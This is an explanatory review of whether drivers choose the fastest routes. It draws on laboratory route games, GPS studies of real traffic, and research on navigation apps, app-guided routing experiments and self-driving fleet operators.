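Information about road conditions, rather than about other drivers, can leave drivers worse off. In *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions* (2014), subjects on a two-route network with changing conditions learned before each trip how good each route was that day. Their travel costs rose, an outcome already known to be possible in theory.

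### Why some groups converge and others do not

Selten and colleagues write that traffic did not converge, while Mak and colleagues write that it converged rapidly. Much of the contradiction comes from what they measured. Mak and colleagues averaged each route's traffic over five groups, whereas Selten and colleagues looked at single sessions. If Selten and colleagues had averaged their six sessions round by round, the standard deviation would have dropped from about 1.7 to about 0.7, and the same behaviour would have looked much more like convergence. The Arizona groups converged on average, but they had hardly settled, since 40 per cent of subjects were still switching.

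| Experiment | People per group | Rounds | Ways to assign people at the user optimum | At the end of the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selten and colleagues | 18 | 200 | 18,564 | about a quarter switch each round |
| Mak and colleagues | 18 | 50 | 3.3 billion | about 40 per cent switch each round |
| Noussair and Qiao, everybody informed | 6 | 40 | 15 | at the user optimum in about half the rounds |
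| Rapoport and colleagues, with a free added road | 18 | 40 | 1 | players converge on the same route |

Whether people reach the user optimum seems to depend most on how many ways of assigning them to routes are equally good. If one route is best for everyone, nobody has to guess, and people can reach the user optimum and stay there. When people have to split between routes, they can settle only by developing different habits, which takes time.

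Small groups also have an easier task because leaving the user optimum carries a larger penalty. In the six-person game, a driver who leaves it pays 25 or 50 per cent more, depending on the route. On the two Bonn roads, the same mistake adds 2 or 3 minutes to a 30-minute trip, which people may not notice or care about. When the penalty is this small, the number of drivers on each road can drift, as it does when drivers have an indifference band.

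Feedback comes third, with a small effect in Bonn and almost none on average traffic in Arizona. It made a large difference in the six-person game, but there the uninformed subjects did not know what their own trips had cost. This comparison is rough because the experiments differ in many ways at once, and no single study varied group size, feedback and the number of assignments separately.

If the variation in Bonn came from independent choices, it would almost vanish among thousands of drivers. If each person has a one-third chance of taking the side road, the standard deviation of the number who take it is 11 per cent of the group for 18 people and about a third of one per cent for 18,000. Variation that comes from a shared reaction to the same news does not shrink like this. Harmless fluctuations can therefore look larger in an experiment with 18 people than they would on real roads,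 and the dangerous ones that come from shared reactions may not show up.

### What travel times from a formula leave out

In all these games, once everyone has chosen, a computer counts the people on each road and calculates its travel time. For instance, *Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior* (2025) trains AI travellers on data from a human experiment in which 15 people chose between an expressway and a local road for 160 rounds, and a standard formula converted the counts into minutes. This calculation leaves out three things.

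- **Queues.** A jam on a real road lasts beyond the trip that caused it and can block other roads. In the laboratory every round begins with empty roads, so the long swings that Davis saw in his simulations, which came from a jam that had to clear first, can't occur.
- **Steep delays.** Most of the formulas rise in a straight line, so they leave out the sharp rise in delay near capacity, which makes swings in traffic more costly on real roads.
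- **Delayed information.** Subjects see correct figures for a finished round or, in Arizona, for the present moment. Nobody acts on the state of the road half an hour ago, which is what made the simulated drivers overreact.

Travel also costs the subjects money instead of time. They know how many others are playing and that all of them will travel again in the next round. They can't leave earlier, stay at home or choose a road for its scenery. Mak and colleagues left out accidents and weather to isolate how people react to one another.

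The speed of the game may matter as much as any factor the formulas omit. A round in Bonn took less than half a minute, so subjects made about 40 working weeks of trips in an afternoon. They remembered the last few trips vividly, and the fitted models put most of the weight on the last one, two or three rounds. The Ann Arbor commuters seemed to revise their memories over weeks. If that is right, laboratory subjects react to recent trips far more strongly than commuters do, and real traffic may be steadier from day to day than these games suggest.

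## Do drivers on real roads take the fastest routes?

Researchers who study real roads, unlike those who run laboratory games, have to find out which route a driver took and how long the alternatives would have taken. GPS records from many cars can supply both, because they show each car's route and its speeds, which help estimate travel times on other drivers' alternatives. Studies using these records found that most trips did not follow the fastest route, although the time lost was usually small. In the one study that also added up the traffic, the totals were much closer to the user optimum than the individual routes were.

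### Drivers around Minneapolis

Zhu and Levinson tested Wardrop's principle with the same GPS records from Minneapolis and St Paul that supplied the estimate of the indifference band. The records cover 143 drivers and 25,157 trips, 6,059 of them commutes, between 26 August and 30 November 2008. The analysis had three steps:

1. They matched each car's recorded positions to a map to find its route.
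2. They averaged the speeds of all participants' cars on each road, separately for the morning peak, the middle of the day and the afternoon peak. They also calculated separate averages for the weeks before the new I-35W bridge opened, the weeks after, and the weeks after the extra lane on I-94 closed.
3. They used these speeds to calculate the fastest route for each trip and compared it with the driver's route, road by road.

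About 34 per cent of all trips followed the fastest route exactly. The share rises to about 40 per cent if differences of up to 10 per cent of the route are ignored. For commutes, which are usually longer, the shares were only 13.5 and 21.7 per cent. Very short trips often have just one sensible route, so drivers easily match it. The share was lowest, at about 5 per cent, for trips between places about 20 miles apart.

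On about half of all trips, the driver's route was less than 30 seconds slower than the fastest, and on almost 90 per cent it was less than 5 minutes slower. But 5 minutes is a fifth of the average commute in the region. About 30 per cent of commutes took a route at least 20 per cent slower than the fastest. A 20 per cent delay is roughly three times the average indifference band estimated from the same drivers, so indifference to small savings can't explain all of the slow trips.

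The lost time is also a better measure than the share of exact matches of how close drivers are to the user optimum. When the 18 drivers on the main road and the side road are at the user optimum, both roads take 30 minutes. If a program has to pick one fastest road and picks the main road, it counts the 6 drivers on the side road as deviating, although none of them could save time by switching. If it picks the side road, it counts the other 12 drivers as deviating. Drivers can use several routes between the same two places at the user optimum, so a low share of exact matches doesn't prove that they have missed it.

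The measured losses are uncertain too. Zhu and Levinson used speeds averaged over weeks, not the speeds on the day of the trip, so a driver who left the motorway to avoid an accident could appear to have chosen a slow route even if it was the fastest that morning. They treated 2 to 7 p.m. as a single afternoon peak, which assigned the same speeds to a trip at 2.30 as to one at 5.15. For roads with few recorded trips, they used the average speed for that type of road. The calculated fastest route also probably looks slightly faster than it is, because a search for the lowest total time favours roads whose speeds the sample happened to overstate.

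The drivers were not a typical sample either. The researchers had recruited people the new bridge was likely to affect, and followed them while traffic was still adjusting to it. Tang and Levinson (2015), in *An empirical study of the deviation between actual and shortest travel time*, used GPS data from the region's 2011 general travel survey and also found that most travellers did not take the shortest path. Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026), in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, say that 40 to 60 per cent of drivers usually take the fastest route. The share among the Minneapolis commuters was well below that, even with the 10 per cent tolerance.

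### Taxis in Shenzhen

Planners mostly need to know how much traffic each road will carry, and 143 drivers are too few to show that. Yildirimoglu and Kahraman (2018), in *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium*, used GPS tracks from about 20,000 taxis in Shenzhen, China, on a single weekday (date not given). They kept only the roughly 190,000 trips with a passenger and based their main results on the period from 8 to 11 a.m.

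Their test relies on how computers usually calculate the user optimum. The program alternates between two steps. It works out travel times from the routes drivers take, and then assigns drivers to the routes that are fastest at those times. At the user optimum, another round should leave traffic as it is. Yildirimoglu and Kahraman treated the real traffic in Shenzhen as the result of the last round and added one more:

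1. They estimated the travel time on each road from the taxis' own speeds.
2. They moved every trip to the route that was fastest at those times, with the same start and destination.
3. They compared the new routes, and the new number of trips through each junction, with the real ones.

They then repeated the exercise with two other sets of travel times. One assumed empty roads, with taxis driving at 100 km/h on motorways and 40 km/h elsewhere. The other added to each road's travel time the delay that one more car causes the other cars there, which leads to the system optimum.

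| Travel times used to choose routes | Same route exactly | Same route within 10% | R² for trips through each junction | Average error per junction, in trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty roads | 28% | 37.6% | 0.75 | 27 |
| Measured times (user optimum) | 28% | 38.2% | 0.89 | 19 |
| Measured times plus delay to others (system optimum) | 18% | 26.3% | 0.60 | 41 |

R² is the share of the differences between junctions that the calculated traffic accounts for, so a perfect prediction would score 1. The user optimum predicted only 38 per cent of individual routes, hardly more than the empty-road times did, so the routes alone give little sign that drivers responded to congestion. But the user optimum was clearly the best predictor of how many trips passed through each junction. The empty-road calculation was least accurate on the major east–west roads, which suggests that drivers knew how slow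 these roads were and adjusted to some extent.

The real and the calculated traffic would partly match whatever routes drivers took, because both consist of the same trips with the same starts and destinations. Every trip counts at its first and last junction, so a busy business district is busy in both. Most of the trips were also shorter than 10 km and 15 minutes, which leaves little room for different routes. Even a calculation based on travel times for empty roads reaches an R² of 0.75. The real evidence for the user optimum is that using measured times reduces the unexplained part from 25 to 11 per cent.

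The test can also make traffic look further from the user optimum than it is. If the 18 drivers on the main road and the side road were exactly at the user optimum, one more round would still send them all to whichever road the program picks when travel times are tied. This problem is milder in Shenzhen, where trips start and end all over a network of about 10,000 junctions. Exact ties are rare, and drivers from slightly different places have different fastest routes.

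The comparison with the system optimum is weaker. Yildirimoglu and Kahraman had no formula for how each road slows down as traffic grows, so they estimated the delay each driver causes others from the spread of the taxis' travel times on that road. Taxis on the same road can differ in speed for many reasons other than congestion, such as traffic lights. The low R² of 0.60 may therefore partly reflect a poor estimate of the system optimum.

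Data from a single day also cannot show whether traffic settles into a stable pattern. Zhu and Levinson caution that taxis may not represent general traffic, while Yildirimoglu and Kahraman assume that taxis with passengers take much the same routes as other cars.

### How wrong routes can add up to the right traffic

The totals come out nearly right even if most drivers are not on the calculated route, partly because drivers who leave a road make room for others who join it. Suppose North Street is the fastest route for 100 drivers and South Street is the fastest for another 100, who live a little further south.

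| | Drivers not on their fastest route | On North Street | On South Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the fastest route | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 from each group take the other street | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 from the first group take South Street | 40 | 60 | 140 |

In the last two cases, the same number of drivers are on a slower route, so a study of individual routes would report an 80 per cent match in both. Traffic counts would still match those expected if everyone took the fastest route when the deviations cancel out, but not when many drivers avoid the same street, for example because they all dislike a difficult junction.

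Partial overlap has a similar effect. A driver who leaves the fastest route for 15 per cent of its length fails the 10 per cent test but still adds to the traffic on the other 85 per cent. R² also gives heavy weight to the few junctions with very heavy traffic, where the Shenzhen trips were concentrated. A calculation that is accurate for main roads will therefore have a high R² even if it is often wrong about side streets.

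In the middle row of the table, drivers pass the average test for flows but fail the fastest-route test, because 40 of them could save time by going back to their own street.

*Local Optimization Strategies in Urban Vehicular Mobility* (2015) reports that cars in a large urban database drove faster on average the further they travelled. A simple model of drivers who try to save time step by step, on a grid with some fast main roads, reproduced most of the reported statistics. Average speed would rise with distance if drivers were trying to save time, but also if they simply preferred big roads. The averages are therefore weak evidence about whether any individual driver took the fastest route.

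### Students who take the same route every day

Neither GPS study measured whether people keep to their routes from day to day. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) measured this in *Routing Games in the Wild* for students travelling to school in Singapore. The students carried sensors that recorded their location every 13 seconds for up to four days in a row. The measurements were made in 2015 and 2016, according to an earlier version of the study, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017).

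Of the 9,352 students with at least two recorded morning trips, 62 per cent always used the same main means of transport, and 94 per cent of these also took the same route every time, so about 58 per cent repeated both. In the Bonn experiment, about a quarter of the subjects changed roads in each round. This supports the idea that real traffic is steadier than laboratory traffic, although four days is a short time.

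A person can take the same route every morning even if it is 10 minutes slower than the fastest one. Many students also had little choice about repeating their route. About 57 per cent of all students in the data used public transport, and bus passengers take the same streets every day because the bus does. Of the students who never changed their means of transport, about half went by car, often with somebody else driving.

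Monnot and colleagues judged students' routes by comparing the travel times of neighbours. They grouped students who went to the same school on the same day, lived within about 400 metres of each other, left within the same 20 minutes, and travelled either all by private car or taxi or all by public transport. A student's regret was how much longer their trip took than the fastest one in the group. The median regret was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the mean was about 6 minutes, on trips averaging 29 minutes. One in twenty students had a regret of more than 22 minutes.

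These figures leave out the fastest student in each group, whose regret is zero by definition. Groups averaged about two and a half trips, so the fastest students made up around two fifths of the trips, and including them would make the median much lower. The comparison can understate regret, because the fastest of two or three neighbours may not have found the best route. It can also overstate regret, because students in the same group could live a few streets apart and leave up to 20 minutes apart.

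Monnot and colleagues also checked whether the same student was fastest every day. This was true in about half of the groups that appeared on more than one day (113 of 230), which they took as a sign of consistency. But in a group of two students, the same one would be fastest on both days half the time by chance, so the result gives little reason to think that the slower students had a worse route. Much of their regret may come from a missed bus or a red light, which nobody can avoid by switching routes.

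In the earlier version of the study, public transport trips took about as long as the best connection that Google's route planner suggested. Car trips took 1.4 times as long as Google's estimate for heavy traffic and 1.94 times as long as its estimate for light traffic. Detours, for example to drop off a sibling at another school, may explain some of the difference.

Over longer periods people use more routes. Zhu and Levinson identified 657 trips from home to work by 95 drivers in the three weeks before the bridge reopened. Even counting routes that overlap by 80 per cent as the same, these drivers used 163 different routes, or 1.7 each. In *Understanding individual routing behaviour* (2016), Lima, Stanojevic and colleagues followed 526 private cars through 92,419 recorded trips over 18 months in four cities of one European country. The paper does not name the country or give the years.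 Drivers always took the same route for only about a third of the journeys they made regularly, though most drivers used few routes.

### Why drivers take slower routes

#### They misjudge travel times

Kim and colleagues tried to work out how long roads seem to individual drivers, using 131,792 car trips that a navigation provider recorded in three districts of Seoul. They trained a neural network to estimate these perceived times from the driver's past driving style, the trip and the traffic. A second program finds the fastest route according to the perceived times, and training adjusts the network's estimates until this route resembles the one the driver took.

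In one example, two drivers started the same trip at 11 in the morning. Neither took the fastest route, which would have taken 11.5 minutes.

| | Time on own route | How long own route seemed | How long the fastest route seemed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 13.6 | 17.7 | 25.9 |
| Driver B | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.3 |

According to the model, both drivers greatly overestimated the delay at a motorway entrance that often jams. Driver A also overestimated the time on a stretch where cars entering and leaving the motorway cross each other's paths. If many drivers shared a dislike of such places, their deviations would not cancel out in the totals.

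But the model infers the perceived times from the drivers' routes, and nobody asked the drivers what times they expected. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of perceived times would lead to the same route, and they choose among them by keeping the estimates close to measured times. The model also has no other way to explain a detour, so if driver A knew exactly how long the motorway takes but hated merging, the detour would still appear in the results as a misjudged travel time.

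Surveys also find errors in how long people think their trips take. Parthasarathi and colleagues compared how long commuters around Minneapolis thought their trip took with an estimate from road speeds, and found that the difference was related to the layout of the streets along the route. They cite earlier research showing that routes with more turns seem longer. However, most of their 4,387 commuters had not reported their route, so the researchers assumed they took the fastest one. Some people who seemed to overestimate their commute may have taken a slower route.

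If misjudgements were random, the stochastic user equilibrium would describe drivers better than the user optimum. Zhu and Levinson tested this on the 657 trips to work, counting an 80 per cent overlap between a calculated route and the driver's route as a match. The fastest route matched 16 per cent of the routes people used. They then changed the travel time of every road at random and recalculated the fastest route 192 times. Together, these calculations matched up to 63 per cent of the routes, leaving more than a third unexplained even with a tolerant definition of a match.

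#### They want to arrive on time

A commuter who has to be at work by nine may sensibly choose a slower route if its travel time is more predictable. Suppose the motorway takes 24 minutes on average but 40 on a bad day, while the road through town always takes 26. To be sure of arriving on time, the commuter has to allow 40 minutes for the motorway but only 26 for the town road. A study of average times would count choosing the town road as a mistake.

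Some commuters may have accepted a slower trip for more reliability on one of the Ann Arbor trips that Wu and colleagues studied, from the university hospital area to a motorway interchange. The motorway route was faster on average, and commuters chose it more often, but its travel time varied slightly more than the downtown road's. Some commuters kept taking the downtown road, which no one would do at the user optimum, where drivers consider only travel time. The data include at most ten commuters a day on this trip, too few to tell whether reliability was the reason.

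#### Time is not the only cost

A driver who values an hour at 20 dollars should avoid a 2-dollar toll unless it saves more than 6 minutes. A free road that is 4 minutes slower is therefore his cheapest route but not his fastest. Tolls don't always explain slow routes, and the Seoul study area had none. Zhu and Levinson describe a study of 1,500 taxis in Nagoya, Japan, whose drivers often used a toll road even when a free road was faster. The researchers attributed this to poor knowledge of the roads or their reliability.

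Zhu and Levinson cite further research in which drivers cared about scenery, traffic lights and the number of stops. Some detours also have a purpose that does not appear in GPS data. In the Minneapolis study, a stop of less than five minutes did not end a trip, so a parent who dropped off a child on the way to work could seem to have chosen a needlessly slow route.

#### They get used to a route

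Lima and colleagues found that drivers who had made the same journey more than about 20 times tended to have one dominant route. Practice would lead drivers to the fastest route if they compared routes carefully before settling on one, but in about 53 per cent of cases the favourite route was not the first choice of a popular online routing service. The service suggested up to three routes, and for about 34 per cent of regular journeys, none of them matched any route the driver used.

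The service based its suggestions on typical traffic, and Lima and colleagues stress that these routes were not necessarily the best possible, so some drivers may have known better ones. The result still fits the simulated drivers who rarely retry a route after a few bad trips.

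## Have navigation apps brought real traffic closer to the user optimum?

A driver who relies on memory may never learn that another route has become faster, but a navigation app can show this before the driver sets off. Wider app use should therefore bring traffic closer to the user optimum, and models of Los Angeles predict that it does. The few measurements from real roads show that drivers have moved onto new routes, but not that they lose less time through their choice of route.

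### What would count as evidence

If apps push traffic towards the user optimum, the time gaps between used routes should shrink as more drivers use apps. Equal times alone are weak evidence of this effect, because drivers can produce them without an app. In the Bonn experiment, the two roads took equal time on average even when subjects saw only their own trips.

The ideal test would compare a city that has apps with a similar one that doesn't, but no city without them is left. Comparing the same roads over several years mixes the effect of apps with those of new jobs, new houses and roadworks. A sudden change would make the effect of apps easier to isolate. If apps had been keeping differences in travel time between routes small, those differences should widen during a long outage. When a new road opens, researchers could measure how quickly app users find it. The Minneapolis bridge offered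 such a test in 2008, but navigation apps spread mainly in the following decade.

Researchers also need to know which routes drivers take, and road sensors don't record this. The app companies have this information because their users' phones report their positions. In the Berkeley doctoral dissertation *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, Cabannes (2022) knew of no traffic control centre or city traffic engineers in the United States or Europe with such data. Collecting it means identifying vehicles, which is expensive and raises privacy concerns. According to *A driving force* in The National, Waze gave anonymised data to more than 100 cities in exchange for information such as road closures, but Google and Apple were unwilling to share theirs.

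### What sensors near Los Angeles recorded

Cabannes studied the I-210 freeway between Pasadena and Azusa, east of Los Angeles, and four parallel routes on ordinary streets that Google Maps often suggested in 2017. On 10 March 2014, the freeway began to slow at 3:30 p.m., and between 4 and 5 p.m. all five routes took almost the same time. Cabannes interprets this as a Nash equilibrium and as a sign that drivers were following live information. The freeway was faster before 4 p.m., which also fits the user optimum if everyone making the whole trip was on it.

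That was a single afternoon, however, and averages over longer periods look different. Between 4:30 and 5:30 p.m., the freeway took about 15 minutes in the first half of both 2014 and 2015. The side routes became about 20 per cent slower from one year to the next, or roughly 5 minutes, which implies that they took about 25 minutes in 2014 and 30 in 2015. The gap between the freeway and the side routes therefore widened from about 10 minutes to 15. If people drove the side routes from end to end, traffic moved further from the user optimum. But many of them may have been going somewhere along the way, in which case they lost no time by staying off the freeway.

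The clearest change is in the number of cars leaving the freeway. During the evening rush hour on March weekdays, the median flow at the Michillinda Avenue exit rose by half between 2013 and 2017, and at the Baldwin Avenue exit it tripled. Google Maps often sent drivers to both exits. Cabannes thinks growing demand in the area is unlikely to explain all of the increase. This is plausible, but the counts don't distinguish drivers taking a short cut from people who live nearby.

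Traffic on the freeway did not get faster. Either new drivers replaced those who left, or too few left to make a difference on a road that can carry about 2,000 cars per lane per hour.

Two other Californian cities have data on routes. In Fremont, a traffic study found that 10 per cent of the drivers expected on the I-680 freeway in the 2019 afternoon rush hour were on two parallel roads instead. In Pleasanton, drivers passing through made up 84 per cent of the traffic on one residential street in 2016. These figures count short cuts whether or not an app suggested them, and they don't measure the time saved. Cabannes reproduces two sets of Google Maps directions through Fremont from July 2019. In one, the freeway and the short cut take equal time, and in the other the side roads are up to 10 minutes faster.

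### Models in which apps remove regret

Cabannes also calculated what should happen if apps work perfectly. In the model, app users know every route and always take a fastest one, while other drivers know only some routes, such as those on road signs. Cabannes measured distance from the user optimum by average regret, the time an average driver could save by switching to the route that is currently fastest.

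To see how the model works, suppose the signs send everyone to the main road and only app users know about the side road. As before, each car represents many.

| App users among 18 drivers | Main road time | Side road time | Average regret | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| 3 | 36 | 21 | 12.5 | 33.5 |
| 6 or more | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The two roads reach the user optimum once a third of the drivers use the app. Further app users change nothing, because both roads already take equal time and knowing about the side road no longer saves any.

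Cabannes proved that in this model average regret never rises as the share of app users grows, on any network whose roads slow down with each added car, and that it falls to zero when everyone has an app. Three calculations show how quickly this happens:

- **A made-up network.** Of 20,000 cars an hour, those without an app stay on a highway with room for 6,000. Two streets can take 2,000 each. Regret reaches zero when 18 per cent of drivers use an app.
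- **Los Angeles.** The model covers 96,077 pairs of start and destination at rush-hour traffic, with the share of app users rising from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of one. Regret falls steadily to zero. On one busy trip, from near Compton to just north of Burbank, almost all app users take the same short cut until they make up 35 per cent of drivers. Then the short cut is no faster than the other main routes, and they begin to spread out.
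- **The I-210 area, car by car.** More than 75,000 cars an hour enter this simulation, and app users can change routes on the way. Cabannes raised the share of app users from 10 to 90 per cent, but only among drivers making one particular trip.

In the I-210 simulation, regret also fell overall, but it rose slightly at 30, 50, 80 and 90 per cent app use. Cabannes explains that the simulated app relied on current and past travel times and ignored the effect of its own advice, so too many drivers took the route that looked fast. This is a mild form of the overreaction that produced swings in the models of live information. The overreaction might have been stronger if app use had risen on every trip at once, or if the app had updated its times less often than every minute.

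The Los Angeles calculation assumes that app users always end up on a fastest route, so it can't produce overreaction. The same assumption makes it unsurprising that more app users mean less regret. The useful result is that a minority of app users can be enough. The calculation doesn't show whether real apps get their users onto a fastest route.

### Less regret, longer trips

Lower regret doesn't have to mean shorter trips. Cabannes shows this with 100 cars on a Braess network. The narrow roads take 1 unit of time plus a hundredth for each car, the long roads take 2 units, and the connecting road takes 0.25. In one version, drivers without an app know only the route over the connecting road. In the other, they know only the two old routes. Solving the model's equations gives these times:

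| Share of app users | Average regret in both versions | Average trip if the others know only the connecting route | Average trip if the others know only the old routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 4.25 | 3.50 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 3.97 | 3.59 |
| 50% or more | 0 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Regret falls by the same amount in both versions, and both end at the same user optimum, but trips become 12 per cent shorter in one and 7 per cent longer in the other. Whether apps save time overall therefore depends on where traffic was before people used them. If drivers used to crowd onto the signposted route, apps spread them out, but if drivers didn't know about a harmful short cut, apps lead them to it.

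### Do apps fill side streets or main roads?

Complaints about navigation apps are mostly about side streets. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* describes French towns, including Tremuson in the west and Lieusaint near Paris, where traffic moved from main roads to smaller ones not built for it. Many people there blamed the apps.

Thai, Laurent and Bayen (2017), in *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Applications*, modelled traffic with app users and other drivers. Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018) reports their results for Los Angeles. In the model, drivers covered fewer miles in total as app use grew, because they chose better routes, but the share who spent 10 to 20 minutes of their trip on low-capacity streets rose sharply. Every additional 10 per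 cent of app users raised traffic on these streets by a large proportion, partly because the streets had carried so little before.

In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (2024), Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues found that navigation services concentrated traffic on fewer roads in simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome. They took trips from GPS data on private cars, got routes from services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, and simulated the morning rush hour with 0 to 100 per cent of drivers following those routes. When all drivers followed them, they used 12 to 14 per cent fewer road segments in Florence than when none did, 4 to 7 per cent fewer in Milan and 10 to 14 per cent fewer in Rome. Traffic moved to motorways and other major roads, which make up only about 6 per cent of the road network. These roads' share of CO₂ emissions rose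 from 18 to 36 per cent in Florence and from 10 to 26 per cent in Milan.

The two results probably differ because the studies make different assumptions about drivers without an app. In the Los Angeles models, these drivers stay on the big roads. Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018) supports this assumption, reporting that before mobile apps most people kept to freeways and arterial roads because they didn't know the others. In the Italian simulations, drivers without an app know the network fairly well. They take the route the simulator calculates as fastest, with small random errors, so they already use many small streets. These routes overlapped with the apps' suggestions by only 57 per cent on average, which suggests that the simulator and the apps evaluate roads differently.

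The advice in the simulation also stayed the same however many drivers followed it, because Cornacchia and colleagues asked for routes on future dates. This made the services rely on typical conditions, so that real accidents or strikes couldn't distort the results. Real apps would send some drivers elsewhere once a main road filled up.

This may explain why the benefits often faded as more drivers followed the advice. In heavy traffic in Rome, emissions were lowest when between 20 and 70 per cent of drivers followed it, depending on the service. At full adoption, emissions were 9 per cent higher with Bing Maps and 2 per cent higher with Google Maps than when nobody followed the advice. In Milan, by contrast, Google Maps and TomTom cut emissions by 19 to 22 per cent at full adoption. Cornacchia and colleagues did not calculate the user optimum or any driver's regret, so the rise in emissions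 only suggests that too many drivers were on the same roads.

They also cite Google's simulation of its own service in Salt Lake City, which found that the service cut travel time by 6.5 per cent and CO₂ emissions by 1.7 per cent. This is also a model result, and it doesn't show whether any driver could have had a better trip.

### Google's experiment in ten cities

In *The power of collaboration*, Google engineers Arora and Kreidieh (2026) describe a six-month routing experiment on real roads in ten large US cities. They chose about 100 often-congested road segments in each city. Google Maps alternated between days of its usual routing and days when it guided trips away from these segments if another route took a similar time.

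Google Maps changed its recommendation for fewer than 2 per cent of the trips it observed, but cars drove about 2 per cent faster on the chosen segments, by the median estimate. Across all affected roads, including those that received the extra traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35 per cent, and by about 0.5 per cent during rush hour.

Because the routing changed from day to day on the same roads, population growth or new buildings can't explain the difference. The experiment is therefore much better evidence than the I-210 exit counts that app routing affects traffic. But drivers had an app on all days, so the experiment compares two ways of routing them and can't show what traffic would be like without apps.

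The faster speeds also don't mean that traffic had been far from the user optimum. When the main road and the side road are at the user optimum, moving one of the 18 drivers to the side road cuts total travel time by a minute. Small detours can therefore speed up traffic even when no driver could have saved time by switching routes alone.

The same design could answer the question directly if Google Maps gave routes based on typical traffic on some days and live traffic on others. Comparing the gaps in travel time between parallel roads on the two kinds of days would show how much live information contributes. Only a company with many users could run this test, and it would have to give some of them worse advice. The comparison would also be less clear if drivers remembered what the app had shown them on previous days.

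### Advice that drivers may ignore

When Google Maps steered drivers away from congested segments, it no longer served only the individual user. Public operators may want to go further and reduce total travel time, which requires some drivers to take slower routes. On the two roads, the seventh driver whom the system optimum assigns to the side road could save 3 minutes by ignoring the advice.

Guo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions*, model an operator in this position during an evacuation. Thousands of residents must leave within a few hours. In each period the operator divides those who are setting off among several routes, and then:

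1. Each traveller either follows the advice or takes a familiar route, which the model assumes to be the quickest one on empty roads. The probability of following depends, among other things, on the difference in travel time, on familiarity and on how well earlier advice worked.
2. The operator sees which routes people took and updates its estimate of how they respond. It learns only from advice that differs from the familiar route, because otherwise nobody can tell who was following it.
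3. Good advice makes later travellers more likely to comply. A detour that turns out slower than the familiar route makes them less likely to.

People who ignore the advice tend to end up on the same few roads and can bring back the jam the operator was trying to prevent. In simulations on the highway network of eastern Massachusetts, a program that planned ahead had lower average and worst-case costs than policies that considered only the current period, even when those policies had exact information about how travellers would respond. The main reason was that short-sighted advice left more people on the road when the simulation ended.

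The operator in this model aims to minimise total travel time and the number of people left behind, not to reach the user optimum. Travellers' trust limits how far the operator can move traffic away from that optimum, since the seventh driver on the side road may find out that the detour took him 3 minutes longer. The travellers learn only whether to trust the operator. Those who don't follow its advice always take the same familiar route, however congested it is, so the model can't show whether commuters who compared travel times would return to the user optimum.

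### Fleets that compete for customers

An operator whose cars drive themselves doesn't depend on drivers to follow its routes. Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling (2025), in *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos*, imagine a future in which every car can drive itself. Each day, drivers decide whether to choose their own routes or let a fleet operator choose for them. The operator wants as many members as possible. Drivers compare the average travel time it offers with what they could expect on their own, and they differ in how much they like being driven.

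Often the operator can get everyone to join by sending its cars along the routes drivers would have chosen anyway, which leaves traffic at the user optimum. This fails if some people dislike automated driving and will join only for a much shorter trip. Every trip takes 30 minutes at the user optimum, so the operator can't offer them a shorter one.

The 18 drivers on the two roads can illustrate what it might do instead. Suppose all of them have joined, and each morning the operator tosses a coin between two plans:

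| | Main road | Side road |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 15 cars, 36 minutes | 3 cars, 21 minutes |
| Plan B | 9 cars, 24 minutes | 9 cars, 39 minutes |

The operator always puts the three most reluctant members on the faster road, where they average 22.5 minutes. The other 15 average 34.5 minutes, which they accept if they like being driven enough. Someone who leaves the fleet averages 30 minutes on either road, because he can't know the day's plan before he sets off. If the operator used plan A every day, anyone who left would take the side road and arrive in 21 minutes, so the operator has to keep its choice of plan unpredictable.

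Averaged over many days, the two roads carry 12 and 6 cars and take 30 minutes each, as at the user optimum. But traffic never settles, and every day at least half of the drivers are on the slower road. In the earlier examples, such swings came from drivers who all reacted to the same news, whereas here the operator causes them on purpose to keep its members.

An independent driver who has to arrive on time would need to allow 36 minutes for the main road or 39 for the side road, instead of 30. Jamróz and colleagues warn that such unpredictable travel times could become common. Their result is purely theoretical and assumes one fleet, one start and destination, and drivers who can easily join or leave the fleet every day. A second fleet that offered reliable trips might attract the members whom the first one sends into the jam.
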